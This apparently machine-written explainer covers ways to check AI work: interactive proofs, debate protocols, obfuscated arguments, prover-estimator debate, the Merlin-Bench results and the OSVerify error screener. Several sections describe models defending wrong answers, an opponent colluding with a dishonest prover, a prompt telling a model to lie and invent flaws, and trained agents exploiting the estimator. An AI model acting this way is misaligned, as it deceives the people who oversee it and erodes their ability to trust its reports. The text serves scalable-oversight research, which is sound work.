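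The heuristic seems right for sum-check, which can't be run on the lawyer's judgments. It counts less against the graph test, which uses only real graphs, but that test settles only one kind of question. Two competing provers can recover the full power of PSPACE with any oracle. Chen and colleagues keep a single prover, and besides their result for cases where a few wrong answers don't matter, they have one for oracles that are themselves low-degree polynomials. That condition would give g(5, 3) a meaning, but there is little reason to expect a lawyer's opinions to satisfy it.

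### A reviewer with a fixed amount of effort

All these results assume that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop that assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Their verifier is a person who may get a check wrong while questioning an AI model about a fixed claim that is definitely true or false.

The main example is a conference schedule that the model claims has no conflicts. Before the questioning starts, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must satisfy, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel don't overlap. In each round, she picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She may also ask for explanations, but these don't count as evidence.

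The guarantee needs three numbers for each round:

- q is the most often that a false claim can pass a correctly performed check.
- c is the least often that the reviewer performs the check correctly, whatever the model has told her.
- a is the least often that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A false claim then passes the check, as she actually performs it, with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). She rejects the claim if any check fails or if she runs out of rounds, and accepts it once the product of these bounds over the rounds has fallen to her target, δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that she then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything she has asked. If the claim is true and the model is honest, she accepts it with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds she needs. Neither result requires her mistakes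 to be independent.

Suppose q is 50 percent, c is 90 percent and the model always answers adequately. A false claim passes each check at most 55 percent of the time, so she needs six passes to bring δ below 5 percent. But her guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is then only 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, and asking more questions would lower it further.

If her total effort is fixed, asking more questions also leaves less effort for each one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which c rises with the effort she puts into a check and falls with how much she has to keep in mind. They set q at 20 percent and call a review certified if their bounds guarantee that she accepts at most 10 percent of false claims and at least 80 percent of true ones. With 20 units of effort, the longest certified review has four rounds. Each check gets five units and succeeds about 95 percent of the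 time, so all four succeed about 81 percent of the time. A fifth round would leave four units per check and lower that to about 76 percent. With 180 units, nine times as much effort, the longest certified review still has only ten rounds.

The shortest certified review has two rounds at every level of effort, because two checks are enough to catch false claims. The verifier can use extra effort to lower her risk of accepting a false claim. The parameters are invented, so the numbers only illustrate the trade-off and don't predict how people will perform.

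Several small checks can still be better than one large one. To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, a reviewer can multiply them out or use Rusins Freivalds's 1977 shortcut. She picks a random column t of 0s and 1s and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues give an example where the false acceptance rate must be at most 5 percent and the true acceptance rate at least 90 percent. Five of these checks meet both targets. A single full multiplication with the same total effort has a false acceptance rate of 6.2 percent, because the reviewer is too likely to make a mistake. But if the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets both targets.

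The conference schedule shows when questioning doesn't work. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements, and if only one is violated, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. With c at 90 percent and δ at 5 percent, the organizer would need 332 passed checks, and a schedule with no conflicts would almost never pass that many. She would do much better to check every requirement once. The graph test needs only 20 questions because a false claim affects every question, whereas a conflict in the schedule affects only one requirement.

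Condition c is the hardest to establish. It has to hold even if the model gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check, and a reviewer's average success rate isn't enough to establish that. The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim, not repeated attempts.

No one has yet tested the method with people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another, without random checks or an acceptance threshold. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to a difficult science question, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it in 12 of 198 cases. That rose to 18 when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the right ones without any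 revision. Questions that sound searching can evidently be useless when the questioner doesn't understand the subject.

### Whether models can produce accepted proofs

Merlin-Bench, by Shu and colleagues, has 100 tasks in three tiers. In the first, the model sends a single certificate. In the second, it must pass an interactive protocol, such as the graph test with 24 questions or a sum-check. In the third, it writes a proof for one of three existing tools: Lean, the program verifier Dafny, or DRAT, a format for proofs that a formula can't be satisfied. The model has ten minutes and one attempt. Every task has a hidden structure that makes a fast solution possible, so an honest prover that can find it doesn't need unlimited computing power.

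| Model | Single certificate (36) | Interactive (40) | Lean, Dafny or DRAT (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
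| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

These scores come from single runs, so small differences mean little. Over three further runs, Terra averaged 12.3 in the last tier, compared with 9 here. The scores also depend on the software around the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 with DeepSeek's own agent software but 32 with OpenAI's Codex.

The models' results differed most on the interactive tier, which also showed that finding an answer and proving it are different skills. Sol failed 16 of the 40 interactive tasks, but it had found the right method in 8 of those failures. Terra had found the right method in 7 of its 31 failures. Some runs failed because the model sent a malformed message or lost track of the protocol. Terra made such errors in 45 percent of its interactive runs, and Sol in 17.5 percent.

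The effect of advice on the model also depended on the kind of advice. Terra passed 9 interactive tasks without help and 14 when the prompt contained practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit. General hints about the mathematics reduced the number of tasks where it had no adequate method from 24 to 18, but it still passed only 9 because it failed to turn the better ideas into complete proofs. When the prompt explained how each problem was built and suggested a strategy, it passed 22.

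Every claim in the benchmark is true, and the verifier's designers know it. Shu and colleagues propose a version, not yet used for scoring, in which nobody has to know beforehand whether a claim is true. The model would try to prove both the claim and its opposite in separate sessions, and it would get credit if exactly one proof passed. This is possible in principle for everything in PSPACE, because the opposite of a question in PSPACE is also in PSPACE. The tasks could then include open problems, such as whether a certain highly regular graph with 99 points exists. If exactly one proof passed, the verifier would learn the answer, but if both failed, she would learn nothing about the graph.

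## Using an opponent to find the step worth checking

A random question had only a 1 in 100 chance of finding the single conflict in the conference schedule. But if a second AI model searched the schedule and flagged the overlap between Lee's keynote and Lee's panel, the organizer could confirm it by looking up two entries, without having to trust either model.

Cross-examination applies this idea to any work that a prover can write out step by step. The prover writes out every step, a second prover (the opponent) points to one that it says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. She rejects the claim if the step is wrong and accepts it otherwise.

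Suppose a model adds up eight invoices, for $120, $75, $310, $45, $90, $60, $200 and $100. The true total is $1,000, but the model claims $1,100. It then has to write running totals that end in 1,100, such as 120, 195, 505, 650, 740, 800, 1,000 and 1,100. Only the fourth is added wrongly. The opponent points to it, and the verifier sees that 505 + 45 is 550, not 650. She reads only three numbers, and would read only three if there were a million invoices. A dishonest model can move the error to another line but can't get rid of it, because a list in which every addition is right ends in the right total. If the model is honest, the opponent has no wrong line to point to.

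### Why two provers can do more than one

Cross-examination is a form of debate, which *AI safety via debate* proposed as a way to train AI models. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Each model wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Cross-examination requires only judgments that the work itself relies on, such as whether the lawyer would accept one particular contract, whereas sum-check needed her verdict on a contract that can't exist. The opponent's search replaces the algebra, so the method works with any oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds its theory on this advantage.

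Debate can also handle work that is too long to write out. The prover states only the situation at the halfway point, and the opponent chooses the half that contains the error. With the invoices, the prover states that the total after four is 650, and the opponent picks the first four. The prover then gives 195 as the total after two, and the opponent picks the third and fourth. One more split leaves only the fourth invoice. A million steps take 20 splits. A computation with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, but it needs only polynomially many splits, so debate can cover all of PSPACE. However, the prover and the opponent both have to know the correct situation at each halfway point, and working that out may take exponential time.

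### How many bits the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question is the smallest number of bits, counted across the input and the provers' statements, that the judge can read while the honest prover can still always win.

Their main tool is a bound for circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each computing one bit from two others, for instance by "and" or "or". If a circuit with s gates answers the question, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For 2²⁰ gates (about a million), that is 23 bits.

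To prove this, suppose the prover claims that the circuit's output is 0.

1. The prover writes down the value of every gate.
2. The opponent names one gate. Reading the name takes log₂(s) bits.
3. The judge reads the values that the prover gave for this gate and its two inputs, which takes three more bits. She rejects the claim if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if this is the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise she accepts.

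If the output is 0, an honest prover writes only correct values, and the opponent can't win by naming any gate. If the output is 1, the prover has to either write 1 for the output gate or get at least one gate wrong, and the opponent can name that gate.

The judge can't manage with many fewer bits. If she reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2ˡ places she might look. When the answer depends on all n bits of the input, she must be able to look at any of them, so she needs to read at least log₂(n) bits. Letting her toss coins and err a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

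The same technique shows that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the questions in the class PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the computer a polynomial-length string of advice, which may depend on the length of the input but not on its content. To turn any PSPACE debate into one where the judge reads this little, the prover also writes out the judge's calculation, and the opponent points to a gate in it. The calculation has polynomially many gates, so naming one takes only about log n bits. Conversely, a judge who reads so few bits can only ever look in polynomially many places. The debaters can therefore leave out the rest of the debate, and the advice can be a table of where she looks and what she decides.

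Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the human effort a debate requires grows only with log n, but they measure that effort in bits, which can take very different amounts of time to judge. Of the 23 bits, 20 are an address that a computer can look up. A person can check the other three in about a second if the gate is an "and". If the disputed step is "clause 31 does not override clause 9.2", the verdict is also one bit, but a lawyer may need an hour to reach it. The theorem doesn't limit how long the judge spends on each step. It also assumes that she knows what every gate should compute, that she never misreads a bit, and that both provers have unlimited computing power.

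### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) remove the need for the honest side to have unlimited computing power. They consider a task that takes T steps, some of which are human judgments.

| Party | Resources |
|---|---|
| An honest prover or opponent | Slightly more computing time than the T steps need, and accurate predictions of human judgments |
| A dishonest prover or opponent | Unlimited computing time |
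| The verifier | Time proportional to log T and to the length of one question put to a person, and a fixed number of human judgments |

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with T, so a thousand-page contract takes no more of them than a ten-page one.

Each party may also question separate copies of the provers that haven't seen the rest of the debate. Barnes and Christiano had introduced such copies in *Debate update*, where they also called this cross-examination, because dishonest debaters in their experiments made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them. A prover that tells the tenant her rent can rise "only once a year" could do the same. A copy asked whether this allows increases in both December and January has to answer before it can see which answer will be more useful.

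Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions on which people disagree. The prover must then state a probability for each judgment it relies on. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and her instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The prover leaves out one study and estimates a 75 percent chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent disputes this estimate, raters look at that study alone, and the prover wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

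The precision required depends on a number K, which measures how far errors in the judgments can shift the conclusion. If no probability is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. A conclusion that requires a thousand "yes" judgments can have a K of 1,000. The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the work. Even when K is 1, the published protocol has to detect errors of one part in 600, and its constants imply roughly 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A version of the proof in Lean uses different constants.

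The guarantee has other conditions. The prover must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time. The prover and the opponent must both predict very accurately how people would judge each step. The theorem allows for noisy judges, but not for questions on which most people are wrong. People take part only during training, and afterwards the user relies on the prover's answer as long as the opponent doesn't object.

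### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out a huge argument in full takes a lot of work. One hope for debate was that the prover would only have to write out the disputed branch. The prover would split its claim into parts, the opponent would pick a false one, and they would repeat this with the chosen part until a person could judge what was left. But this only works if the opponent can tell which part is false.

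A prover could defend the false claim that 8051 is prime by splitting it into two statements: no number from 2 to 45 divides 8051, and no number from 46 to 89 does. The opponent can know that one of these is false without knowing which. If 8051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is not 1, but the calculation doesn't reveal a factor. This number is small enough that the opponent can search until it finds 83. With RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number that nobody has publicly factored, the opponent has to guess which statement is false. The prover then splits the chosen statement again, for about a thousand rounds, and after one wrong guess the prover is defending a true statement.

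This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano also use RSA-2048 to illustrate it, but they don't expect factoring to cause trouble, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were more worried by debates between people on physics questions, such as one about an iceberg. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

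The method takes little ingenuity. The debater picks a related statement that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if the answer is wrong, then argues that this statement implies the answer. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true, or the argument contains so many false assumptions that it can support almost anything.

Honest arguments could look much the same as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out honest answers to two of the physics questions, and in one answer, more than one branch had over 20 statements before it reached anything a judge could settle. To favor the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single statement, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long series of steps in which nearly every one she checks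 is correct, while the other side insists that there is a mistake somewhere. She could reject all such arguments, which would be sound, but she would then reject many true claims.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's task. It no longer has to find the false part, only to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Each round of a prover-estimator debate goes as follows:

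1. The prover splits the current claim into parts.
2. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability for each part, which may depend on whether the earlier parts are true.
3. The prover picks a part and states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. This part becomes the next claim.

In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. In earlier rounds, the rules test whether the estimator's probabilities for the parts are consistent with its probability for the whole. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of an error and loses if it predicted the wrong direction.

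Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. An opponent that had to pick the false part would succeed one time in four. An estimator can instead assign a probability of 0 to the whole claim and 75 percent to each part. If the prover objects that 75 percent is too low for some part and a judge checks that part, the prover gains 25 points if it is true and loses 75 if it is false. Since three of the four parts are true, the prover gains nothing on average. Objecting that 75 percent is too high doesn't help either. So a dishonest prover no longer benefits from a flaw that neither side can find.

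The new rules make an honest prover's task harder. Suppose a true claim has 100 parts, all of which must hold. A dishonest estimator could give each part a 97 percent probability and, by treating the parts as independent, give the whole claim about 5 percent. It would then have rated a true claim almost certainly false while being only three points off on each part, so the prover would gain very little by exposing such small errors.

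Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probabilities of the parts by less than ε always changes the probability of the whole by less than ρε. Their main theorem sets ρ to ½, so errors must at least halve from each level to the one above. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an argument in which 90 percent confidence in each part justifies 95 percent confidence in the whole.

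A prover can make an argument more stable by adding independent evidence. If three independent sources are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. But the protocol doesn't check that the sources are independent, and three news reports based on the same press release may all repeat the same error.

The theorem has limits on the estimator's side too. It holds on average over many questions, so the estimator may still lose on a particular one. The computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of parts per round, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Training might find a good estimator anyway, but the early evidence is discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents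 in prover-estimator games, and the agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that gave the judge no information.

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Elizabeth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it solved her original examples. She reads the stability condition as excluding every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

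### How sensitive an argument can be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that covers the same class of problems and doesn't need probabilities. The prover splits its claim into parts and marks each one true or false. If the opponent shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few parts, the prover loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, and the debate continues with that part.

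Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a topic are correct and support it, and the prover states that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are false examples. A random pick from the 66 then finds a false example more than a quarter of the time. If the prover states that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false example could overturn the result, and a random pick might find it only one time in 50. The opponent can object to an argument this fragile without reading any of the papers.

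Li and colleagues express this as a sensitivity, ρ, which is 4 in the example with two-thirds support and 50 in the one with 50 papers. This ρ is different from the one in the stability condition. If the argument has d levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so 191 debates expose a false claim at least 95 percent of the time. The full argument would have 970,299 statements at the lowest level. Unlike the prover-estimator guarantee, this guarantee holds for every individual question, and the honest strategy works whatever the other side does.

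They also prove that nobody can do much better without knowing more about how people judge. If human judgments are available only as answers to questions, the opponent and the verifier together need a number of answers proportional to ρᵈ. An argument that needs a thousand separate steps to be right has a sensitivity of 1,000, so finding a single hidden flaw still takes many answers. This agrees with Barnes's objection. It also explains why one human judgment can be enough in doubly-efficient debate, where the opponent has already predicted the answer at every step.

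### Unequal or untruthful provers

The results for provers with limited computing power assume that the opponent knows roughly what the prover knows. Geoffrey Irving acknowledged in the discussion of his post with Brown-Cohen that the argument fails if the prover is stronger than the opponent or very different from it, because the prover could make arguments that the opponent can't handle. Using two copies of one model makes the sides more equal, but the copies are likely to overlook the same mistakes. Letting the opponent read the prover's reasoning makes it harder for the prover to hide things.

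The guarantee fails if both provers are untruthful. In the invoice example, an opponent that wanted the verifier to accept the false total could point to the sixth line, where 740 + 60 is correctly given as 800. The verifier would check that line, find it correct and accept $1,100. Rewarding the opponent for winning discourages this in training, but it doesn't guarantee how a model will behave later.

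*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a prompt that tells such an opponent to defend wrong solutions, invent flaws in correct ones, and lie freely. If the solution is correct, its author can still answer the invented objection truthfully, but if it is wrong, both models defend it and the judge hears no objection. Also checking a random step would protect the judge a little, though it would rarely expose one bad step among thousands.

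### Separating the search for errors from the check

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests whether checking an alleged error is easier for a model than judging a whole solution. Its system, OSVerify, screens AI-written mathematics before experts read it. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so it may reject only a small share of them, usually 5 percent. Within that limit, it should reject as many invalid solutions as possible.

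In OSVerify, a proposer reads the whole solution, then its halves and quarters, and lists possible errors. A validator then receives the problem, the full solution and one alleged error, and decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It votes 16 times on each alleged error. OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator judges any one error serious in enough of those votes. The same model can do both jobs, and neither job requires winning an argument.

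The test used 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, 200 solutions from the Hard2Verify benchmark, and 94 solutions to the research problems of First Proof. It deliberately used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, with no access to reference solutions or proof checkers. For comparison, the same model judged each whole solution 16 times, and a vote decided the result. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected while rejecting at most 5 percent of valid ones.

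| Solutions | Voting on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46 percent fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did, and 57 percent fewer after Nie and colleagues trained the validator. Increasing the number of votes on whole solutions from 16 to 64 brought no improvement on the Putnam or First Proof problems. In a more direct comparison on First Proof, the model scored 0.68 at judging whole solutions and 0.90 at judging alleged errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, another AI model supplied the labels for the alleged errors.

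The samples are small. First Proof has only 35 valid solutions, so the 5 percent limit allows one valid solution to be rejected. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds on the test solutions themselves, which makes both methods look better. When they set the threshold with 100 other valid Putnam solutions instead, OSVerify still rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and only 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting, with a threshold set the same way, rejected no solutions, valid or invalid.

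The validator can check only the flaws that the proposer finds. Even with the trained validator, 38 percent of the invalid First Proof solutions passed. Stronger models can find errors that other reviewers miss. With frontier models as both proposer and validator, OSVerify reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field, and found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions held after revision.

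## Checking a few places at random

A verifier with no opponent to point out a suspicious step can still check steps at random. Suppose a model gives her an argument with 200 steps, one of which has an error that invalidates the argument. If she checks 20 steps, she has a 10 percent chance of finding the error. To have a 95 percent chance, she has to check 190, which saves her almost no work.

A verifier who checks a few steps of a 200-step argument at random will probably miss a single error, because the other 199 steps are intact. Random checks work much better if one error shows up in many places, or if the conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong.

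### One test for a whole matrix

A matrix is a table of numbers. To get the entry in row i and column j of a product AB, one multiplies each number in row i of A by the matching number in column j of B and adds the results. The product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices has a million entries, so if one entry is wrong, a verifier who recalculates 20 at random has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it.

Freivalds's test does far better. To check whether C is the product of matrices A and B, the verifier picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. A correct C always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r.

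Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The true product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the prover claims (4, 10) and (10, 21). There are four possible choices of r:

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | Fails |
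| (1, 1) | (2, 6) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | Fails |

A cheat could try to make two errors cancel, for instance by claiming (9, 21) for the second row. Then (1, 1) no longer exposes the errors, but (1, 0) now does, so the test still catches them half the time.

The same holds for matrices of any size. Suppose the entry in row i and column j of C is wrong. Each r can be paired with the one that differs from it only in place j. Changing that place from 0 to 1 adds the true entry to row i of A(Br) and the false entry to row i of Cr. If the two sides agreed before, they now disagree, so at least one r in every pair exposes the error. The chance that twenty trials all fail to expose it is less than one in a million. If the verifier picks the numbers in r from 0 to 100 instead, a single trial fails at most once in 101, because once the other numbers are fixed, at most one value in place j makes the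 two sides agree in row i.

For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, each trial takes at most three million multiplications, while the schoolbook method of computing the product takes a billion. Dumas and Kaltofen (2018), in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra*, require the verifier's work to grow more slowly than that of any known algorithm for finding the answer, so a faster algorithm could make the requirement stricter. Many researchers expected that matrix multiplication would need only about n² operations, hardly more than the check. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25, which Shpilka (2026) explains in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November it released a proof that no method can do substantially better, which Maier (2026) discusses in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent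 of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For large enough matrices, then, checking a product takes provably fewer operations than computing it.

As in sum-check, the prover has to commit to its answer, C, before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (1, 1), it could claim (9, 21) for the second row without being caught. Dumas and Kaltofen describe a standard way to avoid the conversation: the prover derives r from a cryptographic hash, a scrambled number that nobody can predict without calculating it. Anyone can then repeat the check later. The prover must compute the hash from C as well as A and B, because otherwise it could work out r first and choose a false C that passes. A cheat can still try one false C after another until one passes, so a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a false C is too large when r comes from a hash.

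Dumas and Kaltofen also show that a certificate can be shorter if the verifier can ask questions. To check a factorization of a matrix of whole numbers, the verifier can compare the remainders of the two sides modulo a random prime. If the factorization is wrong, the two sides differ by a nonzero number with a limited number of prime factors, so the remainders differ for most primes in a large enough set. An earlier certificate stored the factorization for every prime in the set and used about n³ bits. If the verifier picks one prime and the prover answers for that prime alone, about n² bits are enough.

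### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

Freivalds's test works because matrix multiplication has a convenient structure. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") provides a similar test for every claim in NP. Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved that the prover can write its evidence in a form that the verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits, chosen at random:

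- If the claim is true, there is a proof in this form that she always accepts.
- If the claim is false, she accepts any supposed proof with probability less than ½.

The number of bits the verifier reads does not depend on the length of the claim or the proof. In earlier versions, Goldwasser recounts, it grew slowly with the length of the claim, and that growth seemed unavoidable. The verifier can reduce the error by repeating the check, and with any fixed number of repetitions she still reads only a fixed number of bits. She needs only about log n coin tosses to decide where to look. These tosses have polynomially many possible outcomes, so she can look in only polynomially many places, and the proof needn't be longer than that. The prover can convert an ordinary certificate into this form in polynomial time. The verifier still has to read the whole claim.

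Goldwasser compares the rewriting to an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect damage. One simple code takes every set of positions in a string of bits and lists whether that set contains an odd or an even number of 1s. The strings 101 and 100 differ only in the third bit, but their lists differ in four of eight entries, one for each set that includes the third position. Freivalds's method uses the same idea, since r selects a random set of columns and Cr is their sum.

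To use this code on a proof, the prover first turns every step into an equation between bits, such as z = xy for a step that computes "x and y". Only whether a sum is odd or even matters. The verifier tosses a coin for each equation and adds together the equations whose coins land heads. If every equation holds, so does the sum, but if any is false, the sum is false at least half the time. To check the sum, she only needs to know whether certain bits and products of bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. If the prover has written out the code's lists for both the bits and the products, she can find this from a few entries without reading the proof.

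A cheat could fill the lists with entries that don't belong to any proof, so the verifier has to test the lists too. She picks two random sets of positions, S and T, and forms a third set from the positions that are in exactly one of them. The entry for the third set should be odd exactly when just one of the entries for S and T is odd. Lists that differ from every genuine encoding in many entries often fail this test. She reads a few more entries to check whether the products match the bits.

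The lists in this version are impractically long, since even 30 bits have more than a billion sets of positions. The proof of the PCP theorem keeps the length polynomial by using low-degree polynomials, much like those in the sum-check protocol.

Ordinary prose has no such encoding. As Goldwasser explains, the rewriting starts from a formal certificate and a formal procedure for checking it. A lawyer can judge whether clause 31 overrides clause 9.2, but the encoding would require her to say whether a random half of the argument contains an odd number of correct steps. To answer, she would have to judge every step in that half, which is the work she was trying to avoid. Somebody could translate the argument into formal logic first, but then people would have to check the translation.

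A theorem also establishes this difficulty for computations that consult an oracle giving random answers. No encoding lets the verifier check such a computation in much less time than the computation takes. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) cites this earlier result and proves a stronger one.

### Arguments that survive some errors

Some arguments don't need rewriting because a few errors can't overturn them. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least a share ε of the steps is wrong. If it is false, each random check then finds a wrong step with probability at least ε, so the chance that k checks all miss is at most

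(1 − ε)ᵏ.

The table shows how many checks bring this below 5 percent.

| Smallest share of wrong steps that could overturn the conclusion | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

As a rule of thumb, the verifier needs about 3/ε checks, regardless of the argument's length. When ε is 10 percent, 29 checks are enough whether the argument has 200 steps or two million. If she recognizes a wrong step only 80 percent of the time, she needs 36.

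Suppose a historian asks an AI model two questions about England in the eighteenth century, and each answer cites 20 entries in parish registers. The first answer is that burials outnumbered baptisms in most of 20 parishes in 1741, and the model reports that they did in all 20. The claim about most parishes is false only if the model is wrong about at least ten of them. In that case, if she checks five parishes at random, the chance that she finds no error is less than 2 percent.

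The second answer is that a certain man descends from a certain bishop through 20 generations, with one baptism record for each. If any one record belongs to a different child of the same name, the whole argument fails. Five random checks would find a single false record only 25 percent of the time, so she has to check all 20. This argument is fragile, unlike the first, even though both use the same kind of documents.

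The first argument is weaker than it looks if the parishes share an assumption. In England the legal year began on March 25 until 1752, so a burial that a register dates to February 1741 took place in February 1742 by our calendar. If neither the model nor the historian knows this, she may check five registers and confirm the same mistake five times. The calendar is a twenty-first step on which all the others depend. She should always check any step like this, and choose at random only among the rest.

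A prover that writes its own argument can also pad it. If 10 of the 20 parish counts are wrong, the model could add 180 correct but trivial statements about the parishes. Only 5 percent of the steps would be wrong, and five random checks would miss every error about 77 percent of the time. The verifier therefore has to decide which steps matter before she draws her sample.

The chance of wrongly rejecting a sound argument grows with the number of checks, as it did with the number of parts in a claim. If 2 percent of the steps in a sound argument contain harmless mistakes, a verifier who checks 29 steps will find at least one mistake 44 percent of the time. To reject fewer sound arguments, she would have to tolerate a few errors and check more steps.

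### When the steps are human judgments

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to long computations that consult an oracle, such as a person's judgment. They start from a result by Barbara and colleagues that rules out a general method. For any number t, some t-step computations with a random oracle cannot be checked with substantially fewer than t questions to the oracle. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover at length, and even if a cheating prover has limited computing power.

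A contract with 1,000 clauses illustrates the idea of the proof. The prover claims that a lawyer would find an even number of them acceptable, when the true number is odd. It picks one clause at random, imagines a lawyer who disagrees with the real one about that clause only, and presents the evidence that an honest prover would give for the imaginary lawyer, for whom the claim is true. A verifier who asks the real lawyer about 50 clauses notices a difference only if one of them is the chosen clause, which happens 5 percent of the time. Restricting the prover's computing power doesn't help, because cheating this way takes hardly more of it than proving honestly.

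Barbara and colleagues also show that, for some claims with long certificates, the prover can't make its messages much shorter than the certificate, even if the verifier may ask the oracle many more questions. Both results concern oracles whose answers follow no pattern. Human judgments follow patterns, so the theorem doesn't rule out spot-checks for any particular task. But a method that relies on spot-checks has to assume something about the task or the oracle.

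Chen and colleagues first assume that the task is robust. A computation is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. One changed answer may affect which questions come next. For example, if the first question is whether a trial was randomized, a false "no" may lead to questions about a different trial instead of more questions about that one. Only the false answers count toward ε, even if the later questions and their true answers change as a result.

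Their most economical protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. This prevents it from changing an entry later.
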